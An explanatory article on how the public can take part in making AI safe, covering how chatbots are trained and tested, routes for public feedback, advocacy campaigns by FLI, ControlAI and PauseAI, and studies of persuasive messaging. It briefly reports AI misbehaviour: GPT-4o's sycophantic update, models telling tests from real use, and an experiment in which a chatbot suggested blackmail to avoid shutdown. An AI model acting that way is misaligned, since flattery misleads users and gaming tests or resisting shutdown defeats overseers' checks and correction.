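# Public education and public participation in making AI safe

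## What the public is asked to do, and how input can reach an AI model

Public participation in AI safety means that people who neither build nor regulate AI help to find its faults, judge its answers and decide how it should behave. Public education is the effort to tell them what the risks are. "AI safety" has no fixed meaning. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the British Parliament, describes it broadly as ways of mitigating potential risks from AI, and notes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The term covers both wrong medical advice from a chatbot and the possibility that people permanently lose control of AI systems.

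Organisations with little else in common say that making AI safe is everyone's responsibility. *Build AI for a Better Future*, an open letter from the start-up investor SV Angel, calls maximising AI's benefits and mitigating its risks "our collective responsibility". OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all signed it. The letter gives ordinary people little to do beyond using AI to create and learn, sharing their hopes and concerns, and adding a signature. Altman (2026), the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, goes further in *Our principles*. He writes that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and that key decisions should go through democratic processes as well as laboratories. However, his examples of shared work are defending against new pathogens and repairing widely used software, which are mostly jobs for specialists.

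Others want more from the public. In *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility*, an article for the United Nations University, Marwala wants workers and local communities to help set priorities and evaluate risks. Campaigners make the most concrete requests. The AI Safety Awareness Project, an American nonprofit, sums up its method as "Knowledge → Opinion → Voice" in its slides for *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* (2026). It asks people to take a course, lead their own workshop, and call their Senators and Representative.

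Some appeals for safe AI give the public no task. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's view that elected governments should shape AI's future and that developers should be open with the public about the risks. Under that plan, citizens receive information and vote. In the separate dispute over who should answer for harm when a system fails, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a campaign statement, puts legal liability on developers and deployers.

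The appeals therefore mix two requests, to learn and to help. A person can learn a great deal about AI without affecting any model. Help has an effect only if it enters the process by which a developer (a company or laboratory that trains and releases models) makes a model. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites a Stanford University count in which companies produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025.

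### How developers make and change a chatbot

A chatbot is a language model with software around it. In pre-training, the developer collects an enormous body of text and has the model repeatedly predict what comes next. After each wrong prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts influence one another. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the technical document for a model of June 2026, lists the training data as publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text generated by software. Members of the public contribute through what they have written online, mostly without knowing it. Their combined contribution is large, but no single writer can steer the result.

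**Training on human preferences.** The pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers next train it on good answers written by people or other models, and then begin reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward signal. Because nobody can read millions of responses, developers commonly ask people to compare a smaller number of answers, then train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer.

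In training, OpenAI combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the company's written rules and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the ratings. In an invented example with two signals, correctness has a weight of 0.7 and user approval 0.3. A pleasing answer that scores 0.6 for correctness and 1.0 for approval gets a total of 0.72 (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.0). A blunter, more accurate answer that scores 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.69, so training favours the pleasing one. If the developer changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the same ratings give totals of 0.68 and 0.76, and training favours the accurate one. Members of the public contribute as paid raters or by clicking the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the product, but neither raters nor users set the weights. For mathematics and computer code, an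 automatic check can often supply the reward without any human opinion.

Developers also write a document describing how a model should act, which OpenAI calls a model specification and Anthropic calls a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults such as tone, which users can change. The document serves as a target for training and a standard for tests. This is the stage at which an ordinary person can argue about what the model should do, rather than react to what it did. OpenAI says many changes since the first version in 2024 came from feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather "democratic inputs". However, its own staff draft the text, and a group from across the company approves the final version.

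Someone who persuades a company to rewrite a rule changes how the company intends its model to behave, but the model may not follow the new rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow its rules, because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and does not cover every situation that arises in real use.

**Testing before release.** As of May 2025, OpenAI tested each candidate model with standard sets of questions, long hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and safety evaluations that could block a launch. For its most advanced models, employees and outsiders also did red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its faults. The company then gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one using their ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Outsiders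 can thus take part as invited red teamers or as users in a trial. For some launches, OpenAI also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could give direct feedback before release.

**Monitoring after release.** After release, people use a model in ways no tester thought of, so developers watch ratings, complaints and reports for problems. The quickest remedy is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A developer can also restore an earlier version or correct the fault in the next round of training. These remedies work only if the developer still runs the model. When a company has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies, and a user's report can at best help improve the next version.

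### The routes open to the public

Five routes lead directly from a member of the public to a model or its developer. A sixth runs through the law.

| Route | What a person contributes | Where it can enter | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A thumbs up or down, or a choice between two answers | Reward signals; live comparisons before release | The developer |
| Votes between models | A preference between two unnamed models' answers on a public website | Public rankings, which developers may try to climb | The website's operator, then each developer |
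| Organised testing | Attempts to make a model fail | Testing, before or after release | The organiser, then the developer |
| Flaw reports | A documented account of a fault, sent to someone able to fix it | Monitoring after release | Whoever receives the report |
| Consultation on behaviour rules | A view on how a model should act, sometimes after discussion with others | The written rules | The developer |
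| Public opinion | A survey answer, a vote, a call, a place in a march | Laws that bind developers | Lawmakers, then regulators |

Direct routes that collect more responses get less detail from each one. A thumbs-down takes a second, so a popular product can collect many, but each gives engineers almost no information about what went wrong. A good flaw report may take an afternoon to write and contain everything an engineer needs to reproduce the fault. Consultation collects people's reasons and values, which the other routes mostly miss, but someone must still turn "be respectful of my religion" into an instruction precise enough to train on.

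On all five, the developer can ignore public input unless a contract or a law says otherwise. The indirect route is the only one in the table that can compel a company. Campaigners use it openly. A march for better AI safety took place in London on 21 November 2026, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* comes with poll results meant to show that limits on AI have support in both American parties. In that poll, 80% of voters preferred a description of AI that serves people, protects children and privacy, and holds companies accountable over a description of fast progress with few heavy rules. The figure deserves some caution because the campaign published the poll itself, and the preferred description combines so many attractive things that the poll can't show which of them voters would make sacrifices for.

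Lawmakers have begun to act. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have advanced legislation on the most powerful models. But legislation is a slow route for public input. Amodei (2026), writing as head of Anthropic in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, pointed out that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for the technology to change beyond recognition. While a user's complaint can lead to an edited system prompt the same day, a voter's complaint may lead to a law about a kind of model that nobody uses any more.

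### Reach, input, uptake and outcome

Organisers of public efforts like to report large numbers, and the numbers often measure different things. Four levels of result help to keep them apart:

- **Reach** is the number of people an effort contacts.
- **Input** is the number of usable contributions it receives from them.
- **Uptake** is the share of those contributions on which a developer or government acts.
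- **Outcome** is a measured change in safety.

Suppose a patients' charity asks the public to report chatbot answers that recommend unsafe doses of medicine. The appeal reaches two million people. Four thousand of them send reports, and 900 of the reports include the exact question, the answer and the name of the model. The developer accepts all 900 and adds corrected answers to its training data. The campaign does very well on the first three measures. A pharmacist then tests the model from before and after the update on the same 1,000 new dosing questions, and both versions give unsafe advice on 30 of them. The model has learned to handle the 900 reported questions, but it still has the underlying fault that led to the unsafe answers.

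An effort can also succeed with very little participation. One user's careful report may lead a developer to close a dangerous gap. The number of people reached and the amount of input received therefore don't show whether an effort succeeded, and its results have to be measured directly.

### What would show that the public's part made AI safer

Suppose now that the charity's story ends better, and unsafe answers fall from 30 in 1,000 to 20. The charity would naturally claim the difference. But in the same months the developer may have bought better medical texts or moved to a stronger model. The figure that matters is the gap between what happened and what would have happened without the public:

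effect of public input = rate of unsafe answers without it − rate of unsafe answers with it

A developer is in a good position to estimate how much the public's reports contributed. It can train two versions from the same starting point, identical except that only one includes the 900 reports, and test both on questions that neither has seen, with graders who do not know which version they are reading. If the version without the reports gives 21 unsafe answers and the version with them gives 20, the public's contribution is one answer in a thousand, which could be chance, and the other nine answers of the improvement came from something else.

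Before-and-after figures cannot separate the effect of public input from that of other changes. OpenAI publishes scores for how well successive models comply with its behaviour rules. It attributes most of the rise in these scores to real, broad improvement and a small part to grading older models against newer rules. Public feedback is one of four regular sources of changes to those rules, along with problems that staff find, shifts in company policy and new products. The scores may well show that the models got better, but they include no comparison model developed without public input.

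A poorly chosen measure can mislead as badly as the lack of a comparison. User satisfaction is easy to measure, but it is not the same as safety. Test users liked the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. A drop in the number of bad answers can also mislead if the model has started refusing every question about medicine. Because some models can now distinguish a test from ordinary use, good laboratory results need to be checked against real conversations.

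A clean comparison is even harder for the indirect route. Developers tend to release the same model across a whole country, so a law in California may change the answers people receive in Texas, which would leave no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers then have to use documents to trace whether public pressure influenced the lawmakers, whether the company changed a practice because of the law or had already planned to, and whether the new practice reduced a harm that someone had been measuring beforehand.

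## How AI safety campaigns are designed

Most AI safety campaigns try to influence developers by persuading voters to put pressure on lawmakers. The organisers must choose a goal, an audience, a message, a messenger, a channel and something for the audience to do. In 2023 they relied mainly on statements signed by prominent people and on press coverage. By 2026 they were buying television advertising, paying YouTube presenters and marching to Downing Street.

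### From open letters to mass campaigns

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Street protests against catastrophic AI risk began the same year, with little research to guide them. *Go Mobilize*, which draws lessons from European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, describes great uncertainty about which strategies and messages AI protesters should use.

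FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, released in late 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that development can happen safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Because the demand includes public consent, FLI could use opinion polls as an argument for the policy itself.

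The Statement is short enough for people who agree on little else to sign. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, re-posted in 2026) lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. This range makes the demand harder for opponents to dismiss as one party's project. The wording is also open to interpretation. FLI announced a prohibition, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

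The Statement came with a poll of Americans, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. The 64% figure is the one relevant to the Statement. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, then said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't support that claim, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want to reach superintelligence quickly under some rules.

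Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that an open letter produces a burst of coverage, which only a sustained campaign can turn into lasting attention. They work for ControlAI, a British nonprofit that has briefed lawmakers more than 300 times. Most of the lawmakers they met had never heard of the 2023 statement about extinction from AI. Those who learned of it were unimpressed, because they would expect people who feared that everyone would die to say so more than once.

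### Goal, audience and message

Informing the public requires wide reach, passing a bill requires voters in the right places, and building a movement requires people who will come back. ControlAI wants an international prohibition on superintelligence. Its staff reason that no government will accept the drawbacks of a ban unless pressure comes from many sides at once, so awareness has to spread throughout society. FLI's recent advertising supports state and federal safety rules and is concentrated in a few states. PauseAI, a federation of protest groups, largely leaves persuasion to others. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) expects AI progress itself to alarm people and sees his group's job as organising those who are already worried.

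A limited advertising budget favours a narrow audience. Miotti and colleagues assume that a person needs to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. They would like a budget of $50 million a year, including $16 million for buying advertisements. On a cautious estimate, the advertising money would buy 800 million showings in the United States, or about three per adult, which is too few. Aimed at a tenth of adults, the same showings come to about 30 each. ControlAI could then expect those people to remember the message, but it would not reach the broad audience that its own argument requires.

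Campaigners disagree most sharply over whether to begin with extinction or with harms that people already see. ControlAI has talked only about extinction since the end of 2024. A country that bans superintelligence gives up economic and military advantages, so its politicians will be tempted by half-measures. Miotti and colleagues think people who vaguely dislike AI will settle for these, and only people who believe human survival is at stake will hold out for a ban. They cite the environmental movement as a warning. In their view, it took up so many causes that parts of it came to oppose nuclear power, which would help with climate change.

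ControlAI argues that the main obstacle is ignorance rather than disbelief. In its experience, most people find it intuitive that building something that is more powerful than humans and that nobody understands is dangerous. They haven't heard this from the experts, who soften their warnings in public. Sam Altman, for example, had written that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but when a senator asked whether he had meant jobs, he talked about employment without correcting the senator. ControlAI therefore states the danger plainly and repeatedly, and counts it as a failure when its staff spend time promoting concern about job losses or autonomous weapons.

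The evidence for this theory comes mostly from meetings, and it may not carry over to advertising. A lawmaker who accepts a briefing has probably shown some interest and can ask questions, while someone watching an advertisement sees it for a few seconds and cannot ask any. Miotti and colleagues also say they face little real opposition because almost nobody wants to die, but most sceptics doubt that the danger is real. The Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 report *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* says most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger.

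Events in September 2026 fit the theory better. A researcher at Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026). Tens of thousands of people then signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). The researcher's statement was very plain and came from inside the industry. But reports of AI agents hacking into companies were in the news at the same time, and either the statement or these reports could have led people to sign up.

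Campaigners who begin with everyday harms can build on worries people already have. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk (extinction or a permanent loss of human control) lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Miller takes a middle position, calling job automation and autonomous weapons serious problems in their own right and "a good stepping stone" towards confronting extinction. Opponents see this approach as manipulation. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a commentary from the AI-education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses campaigners of turning to warfare, the environment, jobs and children because the extinction argument had failed and these subjects get a stronger response.

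Even a plain warning needs to give a reason. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on extinction risk, launched a video campaign that it planned to show in cinemas and support with outdoor advertising in New York. *rcc's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten everything we love. The post argues that viewers already agree extinction is bad, but have to visit a website to learn how AI is linked to it. Another user, Caleb Biddulph, thought the video was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea that AI could kill everyone.

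### Messenger, channel and request

Scientists and company heads lend a campaign authority, and an admission of danger is hard to dismiss when it comes from someone who builds the technology. Parents and workers speak from experience. Online creators have an audience that already trusts them, which makes them attractive to anyone who can pay for promotion. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) recounts a video by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who said that a lobbying firm had offered her a high fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. The firm had scripted which papers she should cite and the fear she should show, but would not name its client, and she declined. The account does not tie the offer to FLI, ControlAI or PauseAI.

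The industry's side also uses paid influencers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote largely pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of their posts carried no disclosure. Paid influencers are useful because they seem independent, so each exposed deal makes the next one less effective.

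The channel a campaign uses can change its message. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI risk, told an audience of creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Campaigners who are guided by view counts will learn to choose the most frightening true detail, whether or not it is the most important.

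Easy requests attract more people, but a lawmaker learns less about each of them. ControlAI asks supporters to email or telephone their representatives, and about 2% of its mailing list act on such an appeal. Some 30,000 people have used its tools to send more than 200,000 messages, nearly seven each, so the number of messages is much higher than the number of constituents involved. Da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that representatives care less about how well a message is written than about how many people took the trouble to send one. They also recommend tools that let a supporter register concern in a minute, which increase the number of people who take part but reduce the trouble each one takes.

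### Protect What's Human

FLI began its Protect What's Human advertising on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) gives a budget of up to $8 million, with an initial six- or seven-figure sum for each state. North Carolina got $1.2 million of television, streaming and online advertising, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to 'protect what's human'*. ControlAI's planners use an average price of $9 per thousand YouTube showings, so $1.2 million would buy about 133 million showings, or roughly 15 for every adult in the state. Television usually costs more, but the calculation suggests why FLI might choose five states rather than fifty.

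According to Hardin, large majorities in all five states already supported regulating AI, and several states were considering new laws. The campaign therefore needed to raise the issue's salience, or how high people rank it among the problems that matter to them, more than it needed to change opinions. It also faced competition from Build American AI, an offshoot of an industry-backed political fund. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) had reported that the group was preparing to spend millions on advertising for federal rather than state rules.

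FLI made two 60-second advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands", which show children riding bicycles, farmers running their hands over wheat and carpenters cutting wood. One narrator asks whether the next generation will "be able to think for themselves" (Combs, *'Protect what's human'*). The other says that "the most important intelligence is human", and that advertisement ends with a caption urging viewers to regulate AI. Combs, Hardin and Cardinal & Pine quote no lines that mention extinction or superintelligence, although FLI had launched its Statement only months before. However, FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, spoke to Cardinal & Pine about risks to "the human race as a whole".

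The campaign featured Megan Garcia, who brought the first American lawsuit against an AI chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had held long conversations with a chatbot. She sued Character.AI and Google, later settled with both, and testified before Congress. At the campaign's launch, she said that AI had entered children's lives without their parents realising it and that laws were not keeping up. Her story is about something that has already happened, so people can take it seriously without accepting any forecast. It is a strong argument for rules on the chatbots that companies offer to children, but it has no bearing on whether a future system could escape human control.

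FLI wanted more such messengers. Huxiu found a recruitment page where People First, the public relations firm running the campaign, invited building workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to become creators for it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human* page makes a vague request of visitors, who can sign up for action alerts and tell family and friends about the need for action. Aguirre has a specific policy in mind, in which outsiders would test an AI system before a company releases it, much as drug companies must test new medicines. But a slogan as broad as "regulate AI" would let a lawmaker claim that almost any bill satisfies the campaign, and ControlAI fears such half-measures.

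### ControlAI's paid videos

ControlAI reached far more people through established YouTube creators than through its own channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that all the videos on ControlAI's channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Miotti and colleagues count 14 collaborations with creators, some paid and some free. The viewers had come for science or stories and might never have looked for a video about AI risk.

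The drawback of using a well-known presenter is that they have their own opinions. Green told the newspaper that he takes a range of views on AI seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His openness may well make viewers trust him more, but it also makes ControlAI's message less clear.

Other funders give creators more freedom over the subject. FLI has supported 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, requires that 60% of a participant's output deal with AI's effects on society, which can include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, has a TikTok audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in the African diaspora. Her posts about AI are mainly about work and jobs. Creators know what their followers care about, so a programme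 that hires them for their audiences will often produce content about everyday harms.

ControlAI also buys ordinary advertising. It says its paid and unpaid reach in the United States totals about 200 million impressions, or showings. An impression is a much weaker contact than a view of a long video, since it can last a few seconds and one person may account for dozens. With $50 million a year, Miotti and colleagues expect about 2 billion impressions and a list of 2 million supporters. They give themselves about a 10% chance of achieving a ban on that budget and about 30% on $500 million, and say both figures are based mostly on gut feeling.

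### PauseAI's calls to protest

PauseAI has far less money than FLI. Da Rui and Fournes report that it has spent under $600,000 since 2023 across more than 15 countries, half of what FLI spent in North Carolina alone. Its British group runs on about £100,000 a year.

PauseAI wants its protests to give politicians the public backing to act on AI. Its case draws on a PauseAI conference in Brussels, where Saskia Bricmont, a Member of the European Parliament, backed the group's position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that briefings like ControlAI's can convince politicians without giving them a reason to act, because acting means fighting a growing industry and no voter has asked for that fight. PauseAI follows the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that movements impress the powerful by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, all of which a march can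 show. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* adds that protests bring in recruits and that even small ones can get good coverage because the subject is fairly new.

PauseAI puts its single demand in its name, which makes the demand harder to weaken. Its British group uses a measured tone, positive images and politically neutral language to make people who have never protested feel comfortable. Miller has found that people sign up more readily for a talk or conference than for a march, so he holds the two around the same time and invites people who register for one to the other. For a march in February 2026, his group worked with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on the harms AI is already causing.

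The first British AI protest, in 2023, had two participants. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports that around 1,000 people marched from the BBC to Downing Street in November 2026. Protest has also spread in the United States. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) describes a rally at OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide day of action in October.

A contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, thinks the group has copied the climate movement without having the scientific consensus that climate protesters could point to. As a result, the contributor argues, someone who blockades an office while talking about extinction will strike passers-by as a caricature of a doomsayer. PauseAI's restrained style partly addresses this criticism, and da Rui and Fournes say they will not ally with groups they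 expect to foster violence. The lack of a consensus is a harder problem, and orderly protests do nothing to solve it.

FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI disagree about the message but work together. All three are listed as supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, alongside trade unions, teachers and religious groups. ControlAI has therefore endorsed a much broader list of concerns than it allows its own staff to promote.

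### What a dollar of video buys

Only one public attempt has been made to compare the cost-effectiveness of such communication. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen ranked makers of AI safety videos by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar:

score = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

Qa, the quality of the audience, is 1 for a random person and higher for someone with more influence or resources. Qf, the fidelity of the message, measures how important the content is and how well the video conveys it, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early and respected maker of explainers. Qm, the alignment of the message, measures how closely it matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. Cost includes a fair wage for unpaid work, minus any income from the videos.

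A hypothetical ten-minute video costs $50,000 and gets 500,000 views, with viewers watching a third of it on average. That is about 1.67 million viewer-minutes, or 33.3 per dollar. Multiplying the factors for audience (4), fidelity (0.5) and alignment (0.9) gives an adjustment of 1.8. The score is the viewer-minutes per dollar multiplied by this adjustment, or 60.

Abramovitch and Chen compared their results with a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, which cost $8 million and reached 120 million people. That is 60 million viewer-minutes, or about 8 per dollar. Even if the mainly American audience counts triple, the figure is only about 24, while good AI safety channels scored between 150 and 300. Paying people the average world wage to watch would be slightly cheaper than buying the Super Bowl slot, at 10 viewer-minutes per dollar rather than about 8.

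These comparisons depend heavily on the quality factors, which are matters of judgement. If another evaluator gives the invented video's audience a 12 instead of a 4, its score rises from 60 to 180. Two people who want different policies should also give the same video different alignment factors. The creators' scores therefore partly reflect Abramovitch and Chen's own opinions.

Abramovitch and Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker who posts short clips on TikTok, disagreed even about the factual inputs. Trazzi received a score of 18. He replied that the viewing figures were too low by a factor of ten and that his costs were $8,000 rather than $24,000, which would raise the score to 389. Abramovitch rejected the lower costs and said the correct figure was $26,000, because Trazzi had worked for weeks before his grant began. Trazzi's viewing figures and Abramovitch's costs would give a score of about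 120. Depending on the inputs, the same clips could score below a Super Bowl advertisement (24, with its audience counted triple) or above the good channels (150 to 300).

Multiplying by minutes also assumes that the hundredth minute a person watches is worth as much as the first. Abramovitch defended this assumption by arguing that long videos are more likely than short ones to lead to action. But Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, argued that evaluators should count actions directly if action is the aim. He proposed multiplying views and the quality factors by the share of views that lead to a successful action.

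Trazzi's main example was a video from the channel Siliconversations, devoted entirely to showing viewers how to email their representatives in 17 seconds with ControlAI's tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A collaboration between ControlAI and the animation channel Rational Animations got 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believes, from talking to both organisations, that it produced many fewer emails. If so, its rate was below 0.15%. Trazzi has a stake in how funders rank video makers, and he conceded that his measure may miss long-term effects, since a video that prompts no emails can still be a viewer's first step towards a career in AI safety years later.

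## Which messages persuade people, and which move them to act

Trazzi wanted evaluators to judge videos by the actions they produce. A message can raise worry without leading to action, or lead to action without changing anyone's mind, but most experiments on AI messages don't measure action. Researchers usually ask how worried people feel after reading something. Some ask what people would be willing to do, such as sign a petition or write to a representative. Very few give people a real petition and count the signatures.

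### Concern

Critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three pre-registered experiments, filing their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data. Between February and June 2024, 10,800 people took part, all American except 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risk. Others read five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the headlines differed in topic but hardly in style.

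The extinction headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it by 0.18 points.

The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, this time on a ten-point scale. However, Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and even if all were false, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

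In all groups, people thought AI was much more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. But they rated the two as about equally serious if they did happen. This is odd, since one of them is human extinction, and it raises doubts about how literally people took the question.

People can rate every risk as worrying, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so discussion of extinction could still crowd out other harms there, even if it doesn't do so in people's minds. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. She and Gilardi also asked some participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports only what people believed.

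A message's tone matters as well as its subject. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment that Johanna, its author, ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and described efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised concern the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share giving the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

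The effect of tone depended on the policy. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work and found the article more credible, which may have made up for its weaker effect on fear. Because there was only one article for each tone, some other difference between the texts could have produced these results. Johanna also acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

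### What a study without a control group cannot show

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what looks like a much larger effect. In March 2026 Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. The event lasted about an hour. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the same survey before and after. They estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

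The median exaggerates the change. Respondents chose from seven broad ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people moving up could shift the median to the next range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one.

Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of even this smaller rise came from the arguments. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. Being asked the same question twice can also change people's answers. The organisers could have separated these effects by randomly sending half of the registrants to a different science lecture and surveying both audiences.

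The audience was also unusual, because people who choose to attend a talk with that title differ from people who don't (self-selection bias). Attendees began with a median estimate of 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to rise.

Newcomers seem to have been the easiest to persuade. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. But the organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone who had just heard an hour of unfamiliar arguments may have underrated how much they had known before, which would explain part of this pattern.

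### What people say would move them

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans a set of messages and asked which ones would do most to get them to act, for example by adding their name to a petition or getting in touch with a representative. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), covers 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which favours campaigning on everyday harms.

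They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, which forces people to choose between messages. It works as follows:

1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, picked at random.
2. The respondent chooses the most compelling of the four and the least compelling.
3. This happens 15 times with different sets. The respondent therefore sees 60 messages in all, and each of the 18 comes up about 3.3 times (60 ÷ 18).
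4. The researchers combine the choices of all respondents into a score for each message.

A simple version of the score is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

With 1,063 respondents, each message appears about 3,540 times. Suppose people choose a message as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 500 times. It would score about 0.20. A message chosen as the most compelling 500 times and as the least compelling 1,300 times would score about −0.23. This method improves on ordinary ratings because people can't call everything important.

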